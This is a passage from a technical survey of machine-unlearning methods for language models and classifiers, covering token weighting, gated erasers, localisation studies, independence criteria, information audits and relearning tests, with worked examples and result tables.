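Earlier methods picked the tokens with a grammar parser, a second model or the model's own confidence. Yüce and colleagues define them by their conflict with the retain loss. For a set $A$ of forget tokens, the retain conflict is

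$$\kappa(A)=\min_\theta\Big[L_r(\theta)-L_r^{*}+\sum_{i\in A}\big(\ell_f^i(\theta)-\ell_f^{\min}\big)\Big],$$

where $L_r^{*}$ and $\ell_f^{\min}$ are the lowest values the two losses can reach. The conflict is low if some model suppresses every token in $A$ and still does nearly as well as possible on the retain set.

Their theorem assumes that the forget-specific tokens together have a conflict of at most $\varepsilon$, while each structural token alone has a conflict of at least $\varepsilon+\delta$, with $\delta>0$. Under this assumption, if the developer knows how many tokens are forget-specific, minimising the loss over the model and all selections of that many tokens picks exactly the forget-specific ones.

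For a fixed selection $A$, the best model has a total loss of $\kappa(A)$ plus a constant that is the same for every selection of that size, so the joint minimum occurs at the selection with the lowest conflict. Adding a token never lowers the conflict. Suppose that "O" and "-ring" together have a conflict of 0.1, "because" has 0.9 and "an" has 1.2. Any pair containing "because" or "an" has a conflict of at least 0.9, so the selected pair is "O" and "-ring".

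This criterion's assumption may fail for a large model, which could learn to avoid "an" after this one sentence and use it normally everywhere else. The conflict of "an" would then be close to zero. The definition also depends on the retain set. If the sentence mentions that Challenger first flew in 1983 and no retain text needs that date, "1983" counts as forget-specific.

Computing the conflict of every token would require training a model for each one. Alternating token-weighted unlearning (ATWU), the paper's practical method, learns a score instead:

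$$z_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i).$$

Here $h_i$ is the model's hidden vector at the token and $w$ is a single vector used for all tokens. Because $w$ starts at zero, every token starts with a score of ½. One penalty pushes the scores towards 0 or 1, and another keeps their average near a share the developer chooses. ATWU alternates between updating the model with the scores fixed and updating $w$ with the model fixed.

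The retain loss does not depend on $w$, so it affects the scores only through the model. During training, it raises the probability of "an" again but leaves "O-ring" suppressed. The scorer then gives more weight to tokens whose forget loss is already low. ATWU builds on a form of weighted gradient ascent with the loss $p^\beta\log p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. With $\beta=0.5$, the loss is −0.10 for a token at $p=0.9$ and −0.72 for one at $p=0.2$, so weight moves to the second token. A word that was improbable from the start also gains weight, whether or not it carries the target fact. The learned score is therefore a signal for retain conflict.

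The score works fairly well on TOFU, where it ranked a target token above another token from the same example about 75% of the time, judged by reference labels from earlier work. The best rival scores reached 67–68%, and a score based on the model's confidence reached only 33%, worse than chance.

The next table shows the effects of the scores and the loss separately, for a 1B model forgetting 10% of TOFU's authors. A language model judged the answers to paraphrased questions. "Forgotten" is the percentage drop in the judge's worst-case score on the forget set, "damage" is the percentage drop on the retain set, and "net" is the difference. The "bounded" loss is $p^\beta\log p$, and the last row also puts the token's score into the exponent, which softens the update for tokens with intermediate scores.

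| Token weights | Forget loss | Forgotten | Damage | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bounded | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Reference labels | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| Reference labels | Bounded | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |
| ATWU scores | Gradient ascent | 31.0 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
| ATWU scores | Bounded | 61.9 | 3.4 | 58.5 |
| ATWU scores | Bounded, score in exponent | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |

Weighting tokens by the reference labels more than doubled the net score with the bounded loss. Even with these labels, gradient ascent scored slightly lower than the bounded loss did without token weights.

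On an 8B model, ATWU had a net score of 91.7, compared with 85.9 for RMU and 62.8 for SimNPO. Yüce and colleagues tuned every method with the same procedure, and RMU did much better than earlier papers had reported. On RWKU, which tests forgetting of real people, the gap was similar. ATWU scored 58.7 and weighted gradient ascent scored 51.9, but ATWU still lost 22.7% of the retain score. Each result comes from a single run.

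How the methods compared also depended on the test. A method that targets nouns almost matched ATWU on extraction strength, with a difference between retain and forget sets of 0.712 compared with ATWU's 0.717. But its net score with paraphrased questions was only 35.4, compared with 78.1 for ATWU.

### Erasing from every input

Token weights act during training. Another approach leaves the parameters unchanged and edits the model's internal vectors each time it runs. *SCOPE* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves under what conditions such an edit must cause damage in class unlearning, where a classifier of images or voices has to forget whole categories, such as particular people.

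The classifier turns each input into a vector $z$, and gives each class $c$ a score $w_c\cdot z$. A fixed eraser applies the same linear map $T$ to $z$ for every input, usually by removing its component along certain directions. The theorem uses these terms:

- **Deletion** means that no linear classifier can tell the forgotten classes apart better than chance after the erasure. Cai and colleagues assume that the vectors of each class are normally distributed around a class mean with the same covariance. Deletion then requires removing the subspace $U$ spanned by the differences between the forgotten classes' means.
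- **Retain cost** is the average squared change in the retained classes' scores on retained inputs, added up over those classes: $\sum_r\mathbb E[(w_r\cdot z-w_r\cdot Tz)^2]$.
- **The retain subspace** $S$ consists of all linear combinations of the retained classes' weight vectors $w_r$.

If the retained inputs satisfy $\mathbb E[zz^\top]=I$, every linear map that deletes has a retain cost of at least

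$$\sum_r\lVert P_Uw_r\rVert^2=\sum_i\rho_i\cos^2\theta_i ,$$

where $P_U$ projects onto $U$. The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between $U$ and $S$, which are 0° for a shared direction and 90° for an orthogonal one. Each $\rho_i$ is the sum of $(w_r\cdot u_i)^2$ over the retained classes, where $u_i$ is the unit vector in $S$ that belongs to that angle. Removing $U$ and nothing else reaches the minimum. A fixed linear eraser can therefore delete at zero retain cost only if $U$ and $S$ are orthogonal. For other second moments, the same result holds after a change of coordinates.

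Suppose a face classifier should forget Ann and Ben and keep Cara and Dev. The mean vectors are $(2,1,0)$ for Ann and $(-2,1,0)$ for Ben, so they differ only in the first coordinate, and $U$ is that axis. Cara's weights are $(0.6,0,0.8)$ and Dev's are $(0,0,1)$. Setting the first coordinate to zero makes Ann and Ben indistinguishable and leaves Dev's score unchanged, but it changes Cara's score by $0.6z_1$. The average of $z_1^2$ is 1, so the mean squared change in her score is 0.36. If her weights were $(0,0.6,0.8)$, her score would not change.

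In the benchmarks that Cai and colleagues used, $U$ lay almost entirely within $S$, so fixed erasers always did some damage. The formula predicted the measured damage with an $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00.

### Erasing only from selected inputs

A gate avoids this limit by erasing only when an input seems to belong to a forgotten class:

$$M(z)=z-g(z)\,Pz,$$

where $P$ projects onto the erased directions and $g(z)$ is between 0 and 1. A hard gate uses only those two values. If it is always right, it deletes at zero retain cost, because it leaves every retained input unchanged.

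A real gate makes two kinds of error. Let $\alpha$ be the share of retained inputs that it erases by mistake and $\epsilon$ the average share of each forgotten class that it misses. With $K$ forgotten classes and an erased subspace that contains $U$, Cai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{retain cost}\le\sqrt{\alpha}\,\kappa_R,\qquad \text{accuracy on forgotten classes}\le\frac1K+\epsilon .$$

The constant $\kappa_R=\sum_r\sqrt{\mathbb E[(w_r\cdot Pz)^4]}$ depends on how strongly erasure changes the retained scores. The second bound holds because the gated eraser and a fixed one give different results only on the forgotten inputs that the gate misses.

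In the face example, suppose the gate wrongly erases 5% of the photos of Cara and Dev and misses 10% of the photos of Ann and Ben.

| Eraser | Retained photos altered | Retain cost | Highest possible accuracy on Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100% | 0.36 | 50% |
| Gate with errors | 5% | 0.018 | 60% |
| Perfect gate | 0% | 0 | 50% |

The figure of 0.018 depends on the gate's errors being unrelated to the first coordinate, but they may instead occur on the photos that erasure changes most. If $z_1$ follows a standard normal distribution, $\kappa_R$ is about 0.62 and the bound is about 0.14, still well below 0.36.

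SCOPE's gate compares the highest score among the forgotten classes with the highest among the retained ones. Cai and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the edited vectors from a voice data set with 10 speakers to forget. It identified the retained speakers with 92.4% accuracy with the gate and 80.9% without it. It recognised none of the forgotten speakers in either case.

SCOPE over-forgets by the retrained-reference criterion, because it removes more than retraining would. After 20 speakers were removed, a classifier trained only to tell those speakers apart reached 98.0% accuracy on a model retrained without them but 1.5% with SCOPE, compared with 5% for guessing. SCOPE also leaves the original parameters in place, so anyone who has the model file can remove the gate and recover everything.

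For a fixed eraser, orthogonality of $U$ and $S$ is a criterion. The gate instead relies on a signal, the classifier's scores, but a developer can measure its error rates on labelled inputs.

### What carries over to language models

Errors can be counted the same way for any hard gate that leaves an input untouched when it doesn't fire. If the gate wrongly fires on 1% of 10,000 retain questions, at most 100 answers can change. Cai and colleagues mention language-model systems that withhold an answer or alter activations only when a query concerns forgotten content. In the Challenger case, such a gate might wrongly block "What part failed on Apollo 13?" and miss "What did Feynman dip in ice water?"

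The theorem itself carries over much less well. It assumes that the scores are a linear function of the erased vector, but in a language model, the effect of erasing in a middle layer passes through many nonlinear layers. Fine-tuning also changes the model's vectors differently for different inputs, so it isn't a fixed linear map. A fact is also not a class, and although one could treat each token as a class at the final layer, deletion would then make the model confuse "O-ring" with the other forgotten words in every text, including a plumbing manual. The theorem therefore doesn't give a general lower bound on the damage from unlearning in a language model.

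### Planting knowledge in known parameters

Localisation methods try to find the parameters that store the forget content and change only those. Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so researchers can't check these methods directly. For LACUNA, Boglioni and colleagues chose the parameters in advance and used masked training, similar to Shilov and colleagues' selective gradient masking, to store the content there.

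One study divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights available for masking. Training on texts about a group updated only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text updated the whole model. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set, so the design placed the two sets in different parameters. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models memorised too little to be useful.

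Localisation precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scores higher on a measure of change than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. Boglioni and colleagues computed it with several measures of change and used each method's best result. They compared SimNPO with two localisation methods, MemFlex and AlphaEdit. MemFlex selects modules in which the forget and retain gradients diverge. AlphaEdit edits layers thought to store facts and, like the projection methods, is designed to leave the outputs for preserved text unchanged. A fourth method, OracleGrad, applies gradient difference only to the correct weights.

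These are the results for email addresses in the 1B model. The middle columns give the percentage of answer tokens that the model still predicted correctly.

| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Localisation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100 | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100 | 0.915 |

Across both models and all four kinds of personal data, only the oracle exceeded 0.516. On the 7B model, SimNPO also cut MMLU accuracy by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad cut it by at most 1.5.

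Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other personal data and asked for the forgotten details again, with 200 attempts. The OracleGrad model revealed the fewest email addresses, and SimNPO did equally well on phone and licence numbers. They conclude that a model can stop outputting knowledge it still stores, and that precise changes can make removing that knowledge more robust.

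LACUNA makes separation easier than it would be in practice, because every reported test pairs different kinds of data, such as email addresses to forget and licence numbers to keep. The tests were designed this way because some methods did badly when the forget and retain sets contained the same kind of data. The precision measure is a criterion only because the experimenters planted the knowledge, so in an ordinary model a localisation score is only a signal.

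### Does the right location matter?

OracleGrad's success doesn't prove that finding the right weights is necessary, because LACUNA compares it with other algorithms, not with gradient difference confined to an equally large random set of weights. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) makes the latter kind of comparison.

They fine-tuned every parameter of two models (7B and 8B) on TOFU's retain set. They then trained the models on the forget set while changing only a random 10% of the "value vectors", the rows of a matrix in each layer that previous research associates with stored facts. Finally, they made the models unlearn the forget set by changing either those vectors or an equally large random group elsewhere.

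To compare whole trade-offs, they mixed the parameters of the original and unlearned models in different proportions and plotted forgetting against retention, where a larger area under the curve is better. With NPO on Llama-3.1-8B, the area was 0.619 for the correct vectors and 0.625 for the random ones. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the four unlearning methods on either model. In the main comparison, random vectors also beat all three existing localisation methods tested on both models.

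Five random seeds can't prove that location has no effect. The experiment was also less favourable to localisation than LACUNA, because the retain training had changed every parameter, so even the correct vectors could hold knowledge that the model should keep. LACUNA stored the retain set elsewhere. Lee and colleagues also measured the models' answers without testing whether further training could restore the knowledge. Changes in many places may suppress an answer, but the knowledge is harder to recover when the right place is changed.

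Two other studies support that distinction. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found that some localisation methods made unlearning much more robust than others. A 2024 version of the paper distinguishes components that look up a fact from those that affect the model's output. It proposes editing the lookup stage, because an attacker might otherwise extract the fact from the hidden representations. The benchmark in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) tracks parameter vectors that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but direct removal of the vectors erased the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks.

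### Solving for what to change

Most localisation methods return one list of important parameters. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates parameters that matter only for the forget set from those that matter for both the forget and retain sets. It extracts a circuit for each set, a small part of the network that approximately reproduces the model's answers on that set. It then translates the connections into logic, where an AND connection needs all its inputs and an OR connection needs at least one. A solver searches for an assignment that disables the forget circuit but preserves the retain circuit.

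Suppose naming the O-ring requires components A and B, and naming Sally Ride requires only B. Changing A and keeping B satisfies both conditions. If instead either A or B alone is enough to name the O-ring, both have to change, but the retain circuit still needs B, so no assignment satisfies both conditions and B is in conflict. CLUE first trains the components that only the forget circuit needs, using only the forget loss, then trains the conflicting components with the forget and retain losses.

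The existence of a valid assignment is a precise criterion for the two circuits. But the circuits are estimated from data, and CLUE doesn't update them as the model changes, so the result is only an indication of what is true of the model.

The separation was also far from complete. With WMDP's biology questions as the forget set and a sentiment-classification task as the retain set, about 4% of the components belonged only to the forget set and 44% were in conflict. After unlearning, the share in conflict fell to 31%.

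In that experiment, CLUE reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 64.5% to 28.7% and raised accuracy on the sentiment task from 72.7% to 89.3%. With WAGLE, a rival localisation method, the corresponding figures were 30.2% and 78.5%. But CLUE also reduced average accuracy on seven other tests from 62.4% to 45.7%, because the retain circuit represented only the sentiment task. In a separate experiment on computer security, adding tasks to the retain set preserved more general ability but also put more components in conflict and weakened forgetting.

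## Independence and the information that remains

A model that has stopped giving an answer may still hold the information needed to give it, as Boglioni and colleagues found with the personal data they had planted. Some researchers therefore define forgetting by what a model's hidden vectors still encode about the content it was meant to forget.

### Independence from the next token

Two variables $Z$ and $X$ are statistically independent if knowing one never changes the probabilities of the other, so that

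$$P(Z=z,\,X=x)=P(Z=z)\,P(X=x)$$

for all values. Memorisation requires the opposite. To recite an article, a model needs a hidden vector at each position that reveals which token comes next. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk try to remove this dependence with PINT ("prefix-representation independence of the next token"), the method they propose in *Forget What Comes Next*.

PINT works on forget positions, the places in the forget set where the model should no longer know the next token. In question-answer pairs these are the answer tokens, and in articles or books they include every token. For a random forget position, $X$ is the true next token and $Z$ is the final-layer vector from which the model predicts it. PINT estimates their dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For $m$ positions,

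$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{m^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH),\qquad K_{ij}=e^{-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad L_{ij}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }x_i=x_j\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where the matrix $H$ subtracts averages. An equivalent form is easier to interpret. The kernel in $K$ treats each vector $z$ as a point $\phi(z)$, placed so that the dot product of two points equals their kernel value. Then

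$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}=\sum_v p_v^2\,\lVert\mu_v-\mu\rVert^2,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of positions followed by token $v$, $\mu_v$ is the mean point for those positions, and $\mu$ is the mean for all positions. HSIC is zero when the vectors before "O-ring" have the same distribution as the vectors before any other token.

Suppose there are four forget positions, two followed by "seal" and two by "cold". Each vector is a single number, and $\sigma=1$.

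| Vectors before "seal" | Vectors before "cold" | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| 0 and 5 | 0 and 5 | 0 |
| 0 and 5 | 0.1 and 5.1 | 0.0006 |

The model can tell the tokens apart with the vectors in the top row. In the next two rows it can only guess, although the vectors 0 and 5 still differ. HSIC is almost zero in the bottom row, but a decoder precise enough to distinguish 0 from 0.1 and 5 from 5.1 would recover all four tokens.

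The bottom row is the realistic case. Different passages almost never produce exactly the same vector, and if every position has its own vector, the vector determines the token. Over a finite forget set, HSIC can therefore become small but not zero. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far apart vectors must be for the kernel to treat them as unrelated. Shkabrii and colleagues choose it from the median distance between vectors in the first batch, which gives about 100 on TOFU. With $\sigma$ at 10 or less, almost no forgetting took place, because the kernel treated nearly all vectors as unrelated and HSIC stayed within 15% of its starting value.

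### The bound on exact memorization

Lowering HSIC should lower exact memorization (EM), the share of forget tokens that the model predicts correctly. Some correct predictions need no memory of the text, since words like "was" are frequent. The baseline

$$\text{EM}_\perp=\sum_v P(\hat X=v)\,P(X=v)$$

is the accuracy that the model's predictions $\hat X$ would have if someone shuffled the true tokens. On TOFU it is about 0.01. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that

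$$\text{EM}-\text{EM}_\perp\le C_\theta\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(Z,X)} .$$

The proof uses the function that equals 1 when the model predicts token $x$ from vector $z$, and 0 otherwise. Its average over the true pairs is EM, and its average over the shuffled pairs is $\text{EM}_\perp$. HSIC is the squared distance between the true and shuffled distributions, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the difference between the two averages. The factor $C_\theta$ measures how abruptly the prediction changes as the vector changes.

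This factor can offset a fall in HSIC. Suppose a model predicts all four tokens in the example correctly, so EM is 1 and the baseline is 0.5. $C_\theta$ is 1 in the top row of the table and about 20 in the bottom row, but the bound on the gap is 0.5 in both. Between the two rows, HSIC falls by a factor of 400 with no loss of memorization. On real models of up to 7 billion parameters, the product of the two factors stayed below its starting value at every checkpoint and fell along with EM. A developer can therefore compute the bound after training, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that lowering HSIC will lower it.

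The bound also applies only to the model's own predictions. A different decoder attached to the same vectors has its own $C_\theta$, so a small $C_\theta$ for the model does not limit what an auditor could recover with a trained probe.

The same kind of argument connects PINT to RMU. If RMU's forget loss $L_{\text{RMU}}$ acts on the final layer and averages over the $d$ components of each vector, then

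$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}}\le\frac{d\,p_{\max}}{\sigma^2}\,L_{\text{RMU}},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the share of the most common token. Vectors that have all moved to one point, like the four 2s in the table, can't reveal which token comes next. The converse fails, because the vectors 0 and 5 can give an HSIC of zero while RMU's loss remains large. PINT therefore requires less change than RMU.

### What PINT keeps

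Independence constrains only the forget side. A model that gave every text the same vector would satisfy it. To prevent this, PINT relies on a separate retain loss, which is the mean squared change in the final-layer vectors of retain text. The main experiments left the output layer untouched, so a retain text with unchanged vectors would get the same predictions even if the model's other parameters had changed a lot. But the loss is an average over the retain examples, and its gradient is zero at the start of training, like that of the divergence GU uses.

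Shkabrii and colleagues tested whether the two losses can separate closely related facts by teaching a 1-billion-parameter model the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people. Every combination of occupation and subject was equally common, so neither helped predict the other. The model then had to forget the occupations of 256 people and keep their subjects. Half of these people had no subject questions in the retain set.

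PINT and RMU both brought accuracy on occupations close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Accuracy on subjects fell from 99% to 97% with PINT and to 19% with RMU, even with RMU's layer and settings tuned. These results are good evidence that removing dependence can do less damage than collapsing the vectors, at least for facts with one-word answers.

The PINT paper tests about 2,400 settings of seven methods across eight benchmarks and plots the most usefulness each method kept at every level of forgetting. The area under this curve is 1 for a method that reaches the target with no loss of usefulness. PINT averaged 0.95, and the next-best method averaged 0.90. On Llama-3-70B, PINT lowered accuracy on WMDP's computer-security questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. On BBC news, which was harder, every method lost at least a third of its usefulness before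 it answered questions about the forget articles as badly as the retrained reference.

One benchmark tested for traces of individual training texts by checking whether a model's gradients still correlated with random noise that earlier researchers had added to some inputs during training. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's usefulness, compared with at most 63% for the other methods. The test covered 48 texts, and chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 0.08 on a scale where 0 means undetectable, so the test could have missed weak traces.

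Shkabrii and colleagues also trained linear probes on retain text to predict the next token from each layer, then applied them to the forget set. The probes recovered fewer forgotten tokens with PINT than with any other method. This result is reassuring about an attacker who has no forget data and uses a linear probe, but it provides little evidence about stronger decoders.

### Unique, shared and residual information

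Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the model's vectors before and after unlearning. For a random text, $Y$ is 1 if the text belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise. $B$ is the original ("base") model's vector for the text, and $U$ is the unlearned model's. Together, $B$ and $U$ contain $I(Y;B,U)$ bits of information about $Y$, which partial information decomposition splits into four parts:

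- **Information unique to $B$**, which the audit counts as *unlearned knowledge*.
- **Information shared by $B$ and $U$**, which it counts as *residual knowledge*.
- **Information unique to $U$**, which the original model's vector did not contain.
- **Synergistic information**, which someone can obtain only by combining $B$ and $U$.

The part unique to $B$ and the shared part add up to $I(Y;B)$, and the shared part and the part unique to $U$ add up to $I(Y;U)$. These equations don't determine all four parts, so the method also needs a definition of shared information. One strict definition is the most information about $Y$ contained in any quantity that can be computed from $B$ alone and also from $U$ alone.

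Suppose there are four equally likely texts, and letters stand for the vectors:

| Text | $Y$ | $B$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident report 1 | 1 | a | s |
| Accident report 2 | 1 | b | t |
| Article on the 1983 flight | 0 | c | t |
| Article on a 1984 flight | 0 | d | t |

$B$ identifies the text, so it contains one bit about $Y$. $U$ identifies the first accident report but has the same value, t, for the second report and the flight articles. When $U$ is t, the text has a 1/3 chance of being in the forget set, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. So $I(Y;U)=1-\tfrac34(0.918)=0.311$ bits. $B$ determines $U$, so all of this information is shared. Residual knowledge is therefore 0.311 bits, unlearned knowledge is 0.689 bits, and the other two parts are zero.

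The unlearned model can also no longer distinguish between the two flight articles, but none of the four parts records this as a loss. The audit uses retain texts only as a contrast to the forget texts, and Goel and colleagues deliberately exclude the model's usefulness from it.

### A lower bound on what remains

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real vectors. Goel and colleagues train two logistic-regression probes to predict $Y$, one from $B$ and one from $U$, with a penalty when their predictions differ. They estimate the shared information as the entropy of $Y$ minus the probes' average prediction loss. They describe this estimate as a lower bound, but it can be too high if the penalty doesn't make the probes agree exactly.

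A lower bound can prove that information is present. If the two labels are equally common and a probe is right 90% of the time on new texts, the vectors must contain at least 0.53 bits about $Y$. A failed probe is much weaker evidence that the information is absent. For example, if a model encoded membership by whether two components of its vector had the same sign, logistic regression could do no better than chance, but a slightly more complex decoder could recover the label perfectly. Goel and colleagues suggest that residual knowledge near zero could certify successful unlearning, but their estimator can't support that use.

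These are their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, in bits:

| Method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

The sum should be the same in every row, because it equals $I(Y;B)$ and all five methods started from the same model. It varies by 0.26 bits, so the individual values aren't reliable measurements. The ranking is more stable, since RMU had the least residual knowledge on all three model families and gradient ascent had the most. Residual knowledge correlated with how often two known attacks recovered forgotten content (0.45 to 0.71), more strongly than a standard membership-inference score did (0.24 to 0.51).

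But membership is an indirect measure of forgetting. The original model learned both sets in the same way, so a probe must separate them by content, such as the authors' names. On TOFU, models retrained without the forget set scored only 0.002 to 0.003 bits, which suggests that the wording of the questions did little to distinguish the two sets. On other datasets, as with marginal information, a probe may separate the sets by style even in a retrained model.

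Goel and colleagues also use the probes as a gate. If the probes assign a query forget-set probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, its risk score is $\tfrac12(p_1+p_2)(1-|p_1-p_2|)$. The system withholds the answer when the score is too high. Probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85 give a score of 0.82, while 0.95 and 0.17 give 0.12. With RMU, the gate raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 and lowered model utility from 0.51 to 0.49.

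### Silent outputs and informative hidden states

In September 2026, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues argued that a model's outputs can stop revealing a fact while its hidden states still encode it. Their paper, *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, is separate from the 2025 work on supporting facts that has the same main title.

The output layer multiplies the final hidden vector $R$ by a matrix $W$ to give every token a score. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, which don't change if the same number is added to every score. A direction $v$ in the hidden space is $\varepsilon$-insensitive if moving $R$ one unit along it changes all scores by the same amount, to within $\varepsilon$. Information along such a direction therefore has little effect on the output.

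Let $S$ be the sensitive content of the correct response and $C$ the prompt with the answer so far. Reisizadeh and colleagues write the hidden vector as

$$R=r_0+(\mu_S+\zeta)\,v+\xi,$$

where $r_0$ is the average vector, $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for a given $S$, $\zeta$ is the remaining variation along $v$, and $\xi$ is everything orthogonal to $v$. They assume that $\zeta$ is normally distributed with variance $\tau^2$ and that $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of $C$ and $S$. For the sampled output token $Z$, they then derive two bounds:

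$$I(S;R)\ge\tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S).$$

$N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power, which equals the variance if $\mu_S$ is normally distributed. With a variance of 9, $\tau=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the hidden vector contains at least 1.66 bits about $S$, while the bound for the output is about 0.0013 bits.

The assumptions don't fit a language model. The model computes $R$ from $C$, so $C$ and $S$ together determine $\zeta$. $\zeta$ can be independent of them only if it is constant, which contradicts a positive $\tau^2$. The bound on hidden information still holds under the weaker assumption that $\zeta$ is independent of $S$ alone, but the bound on the output then doesn't measure leakage, because $I(S;Z\mid C)$ is always zero. A fixed context determines the output token probabilities, so the output contains no further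 information about $S$ even when the model answers correctly. And if $S$ has only a few possible values, such as "O-ring" and "fuel tank", $N(\mu_S)$ is zero and the lower bound is vacuous.

The conclusion doesn't need the theorem, though. Suppose one component of $R$ is 1 for "O-ring" and −1 for "fuel tank", and the output layer gives that component a weight of zero. The hidden vector then contains the full bit about the cause, but the output contains no information about it. Testing only the outputs can't rule out this case.

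### Probes that write answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested whether real unlearning methods leave models in this state. For each layer, they trained a probe, which is a new output layer, on the hidden vectors using 80% of the forget questions and their answers, then had it generate answers to the other 20%. On TOFU, almost all the methods leaked more through these probes than through the model's own answers. On BBC news, the probes recovered much of the articles' text even from models that reproduced almost none of it in their own output.

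RMU did particularly badly on WMDP's biology questions, where the probes recovered more from its hidden vectors than from those of NPO or SimNPO. Yet Li and colleagues had found that RMU withstood linear probes, and it had the best result in the information audit. A low score on either test therefore did not show that a model would withstand a decoder that writes out answers.

The new probes also have a weakness, because they learn from forget answers and may pick up facts that help with the held-out questions, such as an invented author's genre. Applying them to a retrained model would show how much they learn this way, but Reisizadeh and colleagues list no retrained model among those they tested.

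They also turned the probe into a training objective, probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS). PARS adds a term to the usual weighted sum that rewards the model when even the best available probe predicts the forget text badly. Only the ordinary retain loss protects other knowledge.

On BBC news, PARS resisted relearning better than the other methods. After 75 steps of further training on a small part of the forget set, its score for word-for-word recall was 26.8, compared with 41.3 for the strongest method designed to resist relearning. The paper describes this as a 61% reduction, but the two scores give a reduction of 35%. The paper also claims perfect forgetting on TOFU, but in its results 13.0% of the answers still implied the true one, down from 26.7%. PARS also pushed a membership-inference score on TOFU from −1.8 to −104.6, while the other methods stayed above −7. The paper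 counts this as a success, although an extreme score can also reveal that the model was once trained on a text.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Another way to measure what remains is to train the unlearned model briefly and see whether its performance returns. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, define forgetting by the result. Let $E$ be a score such as accuracy, and let $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ be the original, unlearned and relearned models. Forgetting is *reversible* if

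$$E(\theta_u)\ll E(\theta_r)\approx E(\theta_0),$$

and a collapse is *irreversible* if $E(\theta_u)\approx E(\theta_r)\ll E(\theta_0)$. For irreversible *forgetting*, as opposed to collapse, the lasting loss must also be confined to the forget set, with performance on retain data and unrelated data close to the original. This definition constrains the retain side directly, unlike independence or residual knowledge. It still needs numerical thresholds for "≪" and "≈" before anyone can test it.

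The experiments applied six unlearning methods to Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, using scientific abstracts and computer code. After a single removal request, relearning nearly always restored performance. The table shows results for gradient ascent after 100 successive requests. Each cell gives the accuracy of the original, unlearned and relearned models.

| Learning rate | Forget set (%) | Retain set (%) |
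|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9 → 16.8 → 80.8 | 65.5 → 14.4 → 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 |

At the two lower learning rates, the model appeared to lose almost all its abilities but recovered fully. At the highest rate, it did not recover at all, and it also lost the knowledge in the retain set. None of the Yi-6B runs met the stricter definition of irreversible forgetting.

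Xu, Liu and colleagues also compared the models' hidden vectors. One of their measures was centred kernel alignment, which is the HSIC between two models' vectors, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the reversible cases, the vectors stayed close to the originals or returned to them. In the irreversible cases, they changed greatly across many layers. These measurements, like other distances between representations, show how much the geometry changed but not which facts it still encodes.

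Recovery also doesn't prove that the knowledge survived unlearning. Further training on the forget set can teach the model that content again, and at the lower learning rates, accuracy on the set ended above its original level. A fair test compares the unlearned model with a retrained model given the same brief training, as Mandal and Gottwald did for image generators. Xu, Liu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by also training on retain data and on unrelated text, which restored the hidden geometry about as well as the forget set did. Unrelated text can't have taught the model the forgotten abstracts, so at least some of the original structure must have survived unlearning.

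## When forgetting must damage retained knowledge

Correcting an update or limiting where it applies works only if some setting of the parameters gives a model that has lost the target and kept the rest. If the same question is in both the forget set and the retain set, no setting does, because any model that gets worse at answering the question has lost something from the retain set.

Most theorems in this area rule out only some ways of forgetting without damage. A local impossibility means that no small change to the current parameters can remove the target knowledge without damaging retained knowledge, although a suitable model may exist further away. The SCOPE theorem applies to only one type of edit, fixed linear erasers.

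### When no small step is safe

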